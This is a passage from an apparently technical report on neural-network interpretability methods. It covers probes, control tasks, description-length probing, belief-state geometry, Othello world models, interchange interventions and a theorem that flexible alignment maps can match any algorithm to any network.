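The model trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, it scored 100% on the test of whether it treated such routes alike.

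The test is strict. A turn counts as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and a single mismatch in thirty sampled continuations counts as a failure, so a small difference in probability can change the result. But the failures also had practical effects. When random detours replaced 1% of its turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

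Failing this test is more conclusive than passing it. If two routes to the same state have different continuations, the network does not implement the street map on those routes, however we group its activations. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require a measure of similarity. The results also show that grouping by activations can appear to succeed when grouping by behaviour fails, because a probe could usually identify the current intersection from activations that led to different directions.

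*Evaluating the World Model* requires a model that already performs the task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) adapts the idea to general-purpose models. It applies a model to many small artificial datasets that fit a proposed set of states, then checks whether the model's predictions for new inputs are the same within a state and different between states.

### States defined by predictions

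Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, extends the Myhill-Nerode idea from the definite answers of finite automata to the probabilities that language models give. In this theory, two histories count as the same state if each possible future is as likely after one as after the other.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle and sees 01 knows that the next digit is the random one. An observer who sees 10 instead can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give 0 a probability of one half as the next digit, but the continuation 00 has a probability of one half after 01 and is impossible after 10.

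Sources like this one are hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities for each hidden state. If η is the current belief state and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, the belief state after seeing x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the new probabilities add up to one. Belief states can be plotted as points, and for some sources the points form a fractal.

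Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from such sources, then looked for a linear map from the activations to the belief states. For one source with three hidden states, the 64 activations at the last layer contained a copy of the predicted fractal lying on a plane. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state was paired with which input.

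Their other source emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between states in the mapped activations closely followed distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the transformer distinguished histories that give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones. The whole pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers.

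In these experiments, internal states that are close together also have similar future behaviour, but the distances are measured after a map fitted to the belief states has discarded every other direction. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer updates its beliefs by anything like the formula above.

In follow-up work, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier positions, makes the pattern differ from the ideal one. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the approach to interacting agents. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly available language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a best R² between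 0.83 and 0.99. Altering the part of the activations that these maps read also changed the predictions, which is evidence that the language models use this information.

Balcells and colleagues are cautious about inferring belief states from accurate prediction alone. On their four main examples, one of the models predicted about as well as a rule that uses only roughly the last four to eleven symbols, which needs no belief states. For one family of sources, the belief states and the next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear map can show which of them a model represents.

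Even perfect prediction would not show how a transformer's activations represent the past. A recurrent network carries information about the past only in its hidden activations, so a perfect predictor must have different activations after any two histories with different futures. Shai and colleagues note that this reasoning is much less obvious for transformers. They also report that a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand predicts the 36-state source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly in its activations.

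## Probes and the choice of how to read activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. The linear map that Shai and colleagues fitted to a transformer's activations is one example. To train a probe, researchers run the network on inputs whose property they already know, such as sentences with a part-of-speech tag on every word, and record the activations. They train the probe on some of these records, keeping the network's weights fixed, and test it on the rest.

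A probe amounts to a proposed grouping of activation patterns, in which those it labels "noun" form one macrostate and those it labels "verb" form another. A linear probe scores each label by a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant and picks the label with the highest score, so the boundary between any two labels is flat. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) probe has hidden layers of its own and can form boundaries of almost any shape.

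### What a flexible probe can find

In the hand-built network's first hidden layer, no flat boundary separates the "yes" states from the "no" states. An MLP probe with two hidden units can separate them by computing the same g₁ and g₂ that the network computes in its second hidden layer, since g₁ + g₂ is 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". But the probe is then doing part of the network's next step itself, so its success doesn't show that the network has already worked out the answer in the first layer, only that the answer can be worked out from that layer.

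A large enough MLP probe can recover any property of the input that the activations haven't discarded. If every input produces a different activation pattern, as in Chalmers's recorder, any grouping of the inputs is also a grouping of the patterns. A linear probe, which divides activations with a flat boundary, can also fit many groupings when there are many dimensions. A straight line can usually split three points into any two groups, and a flat boundary in 1,024 dimensions can usually do the same for 1,025 points. Testing the probe on new inputs rules out groupings it has merely memorised, but the probe can still pass by learning to compute a grouping itself.

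### Random tags as a control

The main attempts to deal with this problem date from 2019 and 2020 and used language models that are now obsolete. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, which gives each word in a sentence a list of activations that depends on the surrounding words. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had.

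For comparison, Hewitt and Liang trained the same probes on a control task. They assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. If "cat" was assigned "adverb", it was tagged as an adverb in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

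| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP could have got most of its score by memorising words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe relies on it there.

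Selectivity constrains the probe rather than the network's states, since shrinking the MLP probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raises selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 without changing the activations. The linear probe also reaches 71.2% accuracy on random tags, which shows that flat boundaries allow many arbitrary groupings.

The control task assumes that the activations contain nothing about the random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. But each random tag depends on the word's identity, which activations often contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption because one of its probes scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective, although another test had shown the opposite.

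### Why perfect probes reveal nothing about the network

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to limiting probes at all. If we want to know how much information the activations R carry about a property T, they argued, we should estimate the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is our uncertainty about the property, in bits, before we see the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the property. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best bound.

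They then showed that this implies we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar. BERT almost certainly gives different activations for different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. Its activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

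The proof requires that no two inputs produce the same activations. The hand-built network doesn't meet this condition, which is why we could exclude the rival way of pairing its items.

The experiments showed that trained probes extract less information than the activations contain. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, and fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did no better than fastText, and in several it did worse. In theory BERT can't do worse, because the word it has read can be identified from its activations. Pimentel and colleagues explained that the probes had too little training data to extract all the information. They concluded that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but left open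 how to measure this.

Mutual information does not capture the similarity requirement at all, because it stays the same under any one-to-one transformation of the activations, even one that moves nearby states far apart.

### Counting the cost in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have a good probe, she only needs to send enough bits to correct its mistakes and resolve its uncertainty. But Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

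In their online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any help from a probe. She and Bob both train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

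where pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns after training on the first i blocks. The code is short if the probe learns the labels from few examples. A second method counts the cost of sending the probe's weights directly, and gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
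|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (each word alone) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Across ten probe designs at that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and code length never did. Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a related part-of-speech task, a probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when random weights replaced everything above the word vectors, so an accuracy of 95.7% is very weak evidence of what a network has learned to do. The code lengths were 192 kilobits with the trained weights and 294 kilobits with the random ones.

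This comes closer to requiring similarity than selectivity does. A probe can label new states after a few examples only if states with the same label resemble one another in a way it can detect. Which resemblances it detects depends on the type of probe Alice and Bob have agreed to use, much as Millhouse's program lengths depend on the programming language.

Researchers were still using both checks in 2025 and 2026. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random tags, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a check on probes.

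Researchers can also design a control around a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the control's AUROC (the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure) by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so they detect more than position. This control is a better test than a general limit on the probe's size because it rules out a specific rival grouping.

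### Black and white, or mine and yours

Another reason to prefer linear probes is that a unit in the network's next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can use a property directly if that property lies along one direction. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, gives linear decodability as an example of a usable format. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode some concepts (the weak form) or all concepts (the strong form) as directions in activation space.

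Experiments with the board game Othello show how much the accuracy of linear probes depends on the choice of labels. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-style transformer to produce legal moves from the list of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes were highly accurate, but linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes could recover the board state with these labels.

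We can see why the labels matter by looking at one occupied square. Let m be 1 if its disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (m = 1) | Black disc | White disc |
| Yours (m = −1) | White disc | Black disc |

If we plot these four cases with m and t as coordinates, the black discs are at two opposite corners of a square and the white discs are at the other two. The line m = 0 separates "mine" from "yours", but no straight line separates black from white. A non-linear probe can still find the colour by multiplying m by t. So the first study's probes could read information that was in the activations, but they may have had to do the multiplication themselves.

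A researcher who used only linear probes and colour labels would have concluded that the network had no usable record of the board. But a linear probe's success is weaker evidence if researchers can keep changing the labels until it succeeds. Here the change was modest, since one rule covers all 64 squares. The new labels also suit the game, because whether a move is legal depends on whose discs it would trap, not on their colour.

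Both studies also changed the network's behaviour by editing its activations, which is evidence that the network uses the board. These edits don't show which labels are right, because changing a disc from black to white during a given turn also changes whose disc it is, so both descriptions predict the same new legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello had learned similar board features.

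### A code in layers

Changing the labels doesn't always make a code linear. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, each network received its last output as its next input. The smallest networks stored every symbol in the same space and marked its position by magnitude, with smaller magnitudes for later symbols. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

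They illustrate it with a toy model that multiplies the scale by 0.4 at each position. We can reduce this to a single number by setting the symbol A to +1 and B to −1, so a three-symbol sequence is stored as x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃.

| Sequence | Stored number | Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1.56 | BAA | −0.44 |
| AAB | 1.24 | BAB | −0.76 |
| ABA | 0.76 | BBA | −1.24 |
| ABB | 0.44 | BBB | −1.56 |

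To read 0.44, we start with its sign. It is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second symbol is B. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also B. The sign always gives the right symbol because the later symbols together contribute less in size than the current one.

From the largest stored number to the smallest, the second symbols are A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B, so no single cut-off separates the As from the Bs. Closeness doesn't identify the second symbol either, since AAB is much nearer to ABA, which has a different second symbol, than to BAA, which has the same one.

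To check whether their networks used such a code, Csordás and colleagues trained an onion probe, which predicts the largest symbol, subtracts it at the right scale, then does the same for the next largest. They compared it with ordinary probes. They also trained networks that received no feedback while repeating the sequence and so couldn't remove the symbols one at a time.

| Probe | 64 units, feedback | 64 units, no feedback | 1,024 units, feedback |
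|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% | 99% |
| MLP | 4% | 95% | 100% |
| Onion | 97% | 96% | 100% |

The small network with feedback repeated 97% of sequences perfectly, so the information must have been in its activations. A researcher who accepted only linear groupings or relied on the MLP probe would have missed it. A flexible probe can represent many groupings, but training won't necessarily find the right one.

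The onion probe also did well on the small network without feedback, a clear case where a probe can read information in a form the network doesn't seem to use. When Csordás and colleagues edited a symbol according to the onion code, the output changed as intended 87% of the time in the small network with feedback, but only 41% in the one without. In the largest network with feedback, onion edits worked 94% of the time and linear edits worked every time, so they couldn't exclude either grouping.

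This is a narrow counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues found onion codes only in small networks of one recurrent type, and such codes suit a task in which the network reads its memory in a fixed order. They suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers but did not test this.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

We therefore need a way to distinguish information that a probe can read from information that the network uses. For example, a probe could read the hand-built network's items from the idle units that copied them, although those units had no effect on the answer.

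Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

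A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. To test whether the network uses the information, Harding proposes changing the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while the results of probes for other properties barely change. The network's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. If the model switched to "was" instead, we would have changed something else.

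The test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake the model makes. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the result supports the researcher's suspicion.

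This criterion rules out defining the macrostate "noun" as every state that a noun produces, because then no noun could ever be in the wrong group. We have to define the group some other way, such as by how later layers respond. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a particular task. That is a good reason not to equate misrepresentation with failure at the task, but we still need groups that an input can fall into wrongly.

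Harding also offers a principled reason for limiting probes. We don't know how the rest of a network decodes its activations, so a probe stands in for that decoder and should be one that the later layers could plausibly match. The limit therefore depends on the network rather than on physical likeness or the observer's convenience. Harding suggests preferring linear probes, and the smallest ones that succeed, but leaves both preferences open to revision. A mistaken idea of the decoder can make the tests misleading. In the small recurrent networks with feedback, linear probes read only 1% of sequences correctly, so someone who used only linear probes would conclude that the hidden state carried almost no information about a sequence that the network was about to repeat.

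## Swapping activations and the proof that any algorithm can be matched

A probe only reads activations, so it can't show whether the rest of the network relies on them. To find out, researchers change some activations and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the base, but replace part of its activations with the values they take on another input, the source. They then make the same swap in the algorithm by giving one of its variables the value it has on the source. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

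In the hand-built network, the units h₁ and h₂ are supposed to hold B₁, the variable for whether the first pair matches. We already made one such swap when we replaced the first pair's activations with (0, 0), and the answer changed as the algorithm predicts. Sixteen inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and the network's output agrees with the algorithm's for all of them, so the IIA is 100%.

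We can also use these 256 swaps to test the rival algorithm, which compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. If we assume h₁ and h₂ hold the result of comparing x₁ with x₃, the network's output matches the algorithm's in only 128 cases. This IIA of 50% is no better than guessing, even though the two algorithms give the same answer for every ordinary input.

Swaps don't always distinguish between algorithms. Network A has a single hidden unit, so copying its activation from a source always produces the source's output. Both "add one, then double" and "double, then add two" predict that output, so both get an IIA of 100%.

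Causal abstraction is the general relation that these tests look for. As Geiger and colleagues define it, we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. The results must be the same:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. In a constructive abstraction, each of the algorithm's variables also has its own set of units, as B₁ does in the hand-built network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without this assignment, even an exact match under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

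### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks often spread a variable over many units, so swapping whole units may not isolate it. An alignment map φ re-describes a layer's activations as an equally long list of new coordinates, and its inverse φ⁻¹ turns them back into activations. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, trains such a map:

1. Choose an algorithm and a layer, and decide how many new coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
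2. Pick a base and a source, run the network on both, and apply φ to the layer's activations.
3. Copy the coordinates assigned to one variable from the source into the base.
4. Apply φ⁻¹ and let the rest of the network run on the result.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm to get the target output.
6. Adjust φ so that the network gives the target output a higher probability, without changing the network's weights.
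7. Repeat with many bases and sources, then measure the IIA on pairs that were not part of the training.

Training minimises −Σₙ log p(yₙ | base n, swap n), where yₙ is the target output for pair n. The map is usually a rotation.

This procedure doesn't specify which activation patterns count as "the pair matches". Researchers take a low training loss as sufficient evidence that suitable groups exist. DAS therefore groups states only by what happens after a swap, and any physical similarity between them must come from limits on φ.

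### Three tests that exchange states

DAS, Schiller's swapping constraint and causal scrubbing all test a grouping by exchanging states. Chan and colleagues described causal scrubbing on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022. Researchers first hypothesise which parts of a network matter and which features of the input each part responds to. They then replace each part's activations with those from another input that has the same feature, and replace activations they think are irrelevant with those from any input. If the network then does worse, the hypothesis is missing something.

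The comparison between the three is this report's own:

| Test | States exchanged | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping constraint | Two states in the same group | The system's organisation stays the same |
| Causal scrubbing | Activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | The network does as well as before |
| Interchange intervention | Activations of one part on any two inputs | The output changes as the algorithm predicts |

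Causal scrubbing is the closest to Schiller's test, because both exchange states within a group and check that nothing important changes. In the hand-built network, both would exchange (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two possible states when the first pair differs. An interchange intervention can also replace (1, 0) with (0, 0), and then the answer has to change.

This matters when the groups are very small. If each group contains only one activation pattern, there is nothing to swap within a group, so the hypothesis passes trivially. An interchange intervention still compares different groups and can show that the algorithm makes wrong predictions about them.

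DAS differs from Schiller's strong reading mainly in its alignment map, φ. The strong reading forbids adjusting a system's input and output devices after an exchange. DAS applies φ just before the exchange and φ⁻¹ just after it, and training adjusts both until the outputs are right. A simple rotation can do little of the algorithm's computation, but a more flexible map could do some of it, as the output device did for the bucket.

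### A variable that appears on re-description

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two circuits that compute the same function as the hand-built network. Both use XNOR, which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Circuit M is the intended algorithm, and its output C is XNOR(B₁, B₂).

The other circuit, M\*, also checks the first pair and stores the result as D₁, but nothing else in the circuit uses D₁. A single component, D₂, takes all four items and computes the final answer in one step, and the output copies D₂. No variable in M\* records whether the second pair matches. But we can get one by replacing D₂ with XNOR(D₁, D₂):

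| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | XNOR(D₁, D₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different | Different | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column equals B₂. The re-description loses no information, because D₁ and B₂ together determine D₂. Under this map, M is a causal abstraction of M\*.

One swap shows where the right answer comes from. Suppose the base is 1, 0, 1, 1, where only the second pair matches, and the source is 1, 1, 1, 0, where only the first does. The base has B₁ = 0, and we copy B₂ = 0 from the source. Both pairs now count as different, so M predicts "yes". To turn the new description back into a state of M\*, we need XNOR(0, D₂) to be 0, so D₂ must be 1. The output is then 1, or "yes". D₂ was 0 on both the base and the source, so the 1 came from the map, which produced it by carrying out the last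 step of M.

Some of the required interventions are stranger. Setting B₁ to 0 means setting D₁ to 0 and rewiring D₂ to indicate whether the second pair differs. (At least one copy of the paper gives the settings for B₁ = 1 here.) Changing D₁ alone would have no effect, so the intervention's entire effect comes from the rewiring. Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people will deny that M\* runs the algorithm M.

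A similarity requirement could support that denial. The macrostate B₂ = 1 contains the states (1, 1) and (0, 0) of D₁ and D₂, which are opposite corners of a square. Each is closer to both states in the other group than to the other state in its own, and no straight line separates the two groups. The black and white discs in Othello follow the same pattern.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted alignment maps, this kind of re-description is almost always available. Their Theorem 1 says that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, under interchange interventions, if five assumptions hold:

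1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output, and does so without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
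5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose there are four inputs, and we want a layer with two units to hold an algorithm's only intermediate variable, V. We choose φ so that both new coordinates are 1 for the first input, 2 for the second, 3 for the third and 4 for the fourth. We assign the first coordinate to V. Since that coordinate identifies the input, it determines V.

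Copying the first coordinate of the third input's pair into the first input's pair gives (3, 1), which no input produces. The algorithm determines the right output when V comes from the third input and everything else comes from the first. We look for an activation vector that no input produces and that leads the network to this output, and define φ⁻¹(3, 1) to be that vector, so the swap gives the right output. We do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs.

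With n inputs, this construction needs n² − n such choices, or 240 for sixteen inputs. The list works much like the output device on the bucket, because the algorithm comes from the map and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct.

There are always enough activation vectors to choose from. A network's output varies continuously with its activations, so if one vector leads to a clear answer, all vectors sufficiently close to it lead to the same answer. That region contains uncountably many vectors, which is more than the countable number of inputs and swaps between them. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer for algorithms with several variables.

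The theorem assumes that different inputs produce different activations, so each layer is a complete record of the input, like Chalmers's recorder. The hand-built network doesn't meet this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets it, if we ignore rounding. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in the small trained networks they examined.

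The assumption about outputs is less secure. In some language models, no activation vector can make certain words the most likely output, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare. The assumption of countable inputs holds for text and digital images but not for inputs that can take any real value.

### Matching algorithms to random networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest only selected units, the linear ones rotated or reflected the activations, and the most flexible were RevNets, neural networks that can be run backwards.

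Their first task was a version of the one that the hand-built network solves. Each of the four items was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network had three layers of 16 units. After training it was more than 99% accurate. They tried to match it to three algorithms, which:

- compare both pairs, then compare the results;
- compare only the left pair, then do the rest in one step;
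- copy the first item, then do the rest in one step.

With linear maps, the IIA for the two algorithms that compare pairs was much lower in the third layer than in the first. With RevNets, it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network makes these comparisons early and that their results are no longer available by the third layer.

For the algorithm that compares both pairs, the best of five RevNet runs also reached an IIA of more than 80% in the first layer of a network with random weights. A random network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. If the base and the source are the same, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, and the network gives its usual wrong answers. The map can produce right answers only for states that combine two different inputs, but almost all the swaps in a test create such states.

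The algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50% with every type of map, although the theorem suggests a match should exist. Sutter and colleagues think their RevNets were too small, since further experiments indicated that the first item was still present in the activations. The task is probably also harder for the map, because after a swap it has to compute whether the source's first item equals the base's second item, a comparison the network never made. For the other two algorithms, the map only has to transfer a yes or no for each pair.

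Their second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each model receives text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue it with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

| Pythia models | Solve the task after training? | IIA with random weights | IIA after training |
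|---|---|---|---|
| 31M and 70M | No | Perfect | Lower, but the algorithm still aligns |
| 160M and 410M | Yes | Perfect | Near-perfect |

These maps were RevNets applied to a middle layer. The small models were harder to match after training than before, whereas we would expect the opposite if IIA measured how well a model had learned the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the small models' activations lie mostly along a few directions, so the map can't easily extract the information needed for a match.

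The 410M model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, while the IIA of a linear map rose roughly with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end. A random network is therefore a useful baseline, much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. If a map matches an algorithm equally well before and after training, its success is not evidence of what the network has learned. Linear maps can have this problem too, since earlier studies sometimes found that they gave above-chance IIA in random networks.

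We also can't dismiss all the RevNet results as memorisation, because the learned maps worked on held-out inputs, while the theorem only guarantees a map that fits a known set of inputs. But the IIA was low when the people in the test sentences had names that never appeared in training. The map had probably learned which activations lead to particular names, rather than a general way to exchange the two people.

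### Accepting the result or restricting the maps

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative unless researchers assume something about how networks encode information. Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in another form, but unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network, and there is no principled way to choose a middle ground. They compare this problem to the older debate about how flexible a probe should be, which they consider unresolved. They recommend using linear maps when researchers have a reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity case by case. The results for the 410M model seem to support linear encoding, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this impression formally.

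Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a new triviality argument that is stronger than Putnam's, but they are inclined to accept its consequence. They hold that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of admissible maps, and that even the class of all maps gives a legitimate, if minimal, notion of implementation. Implementation in this minimal sense still provides perfect control, because every change to the algorithm has a corresponding change to the network with the predicted effect, and one can change each variable without disturbing the others. But they think a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true and still explain very little, for instance because it doesn't help to predict what the network will do with new inputs.

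The appeal to control is weaker than it looks, because anyone who can write arbitrary activations into a layer can already produce any output that the later layers allow. In the proof, the map looks up the algorithm's answer and writes in a vector that produces it, so it would give equally good control for any other algorithm. Accepting all maps also means that two researchers with rival algorithms are both right about implementation, and their dispute becomes one about explanation.

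Geiger and colleagues are also reassured by how hard the maps were to find, saying that even reversible networks could not learn them. Those networks did fail to learn maps for the algorithm that copies the first item, but the same kind of network learned excellent maps for the other algorithms.

Most researchers avoid the theorem by restricting the maps, usually to rotations. Geiger and colleagues note that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form, so the restriction may not exclude much. Even restricted maps may not give a unique answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that more than one map can connect a given network to a given algorithm. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one network, and that one algorithm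 can fit different parts of it.

### Illusions and parasites

Even a rotation can connect unrelated parts of a network. Makelov and colleagues (2024) called this an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer has two units, d and r. On ordinary inputs, d is 1 or −1 depending on some feature, and r is always 0. Later layers ignore d but respond to r. Now take a base with d = −1 and a source with d = 1, and replace only the base's position along the diagonal between the two axes with the source's. The base's state changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Since r is now 1, the output changes, and it looks as if the network uses the feature.

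Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because part of it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. A network's genuine representations may also lie partly in such directions. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued in the reply that the verdict depends on how one defines causality, and Jørgensen and colleagues made the same point in 2025.

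The hand-built network supports Wu and colleagues' argument. Its next layer responds to h₁ + h₂ and ignores h₁ − h₂, but the states (0, 0) and (1, 0) differ in both. An ordinary swap of h₁ and h₂ therefore also changes the difference, which later layers ignore, even though these units do hold B₁. Swapping only the sum would avoid this, but with (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source it gives (0.5, −0.5), and a ReLU unit can't have a negative activation. So in this network we can't both avoid ignored directions and stay within states the network could enter.

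*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem, in which both directions can be active on ordinary inputs. Its thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. It then adds a unit that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing weights.

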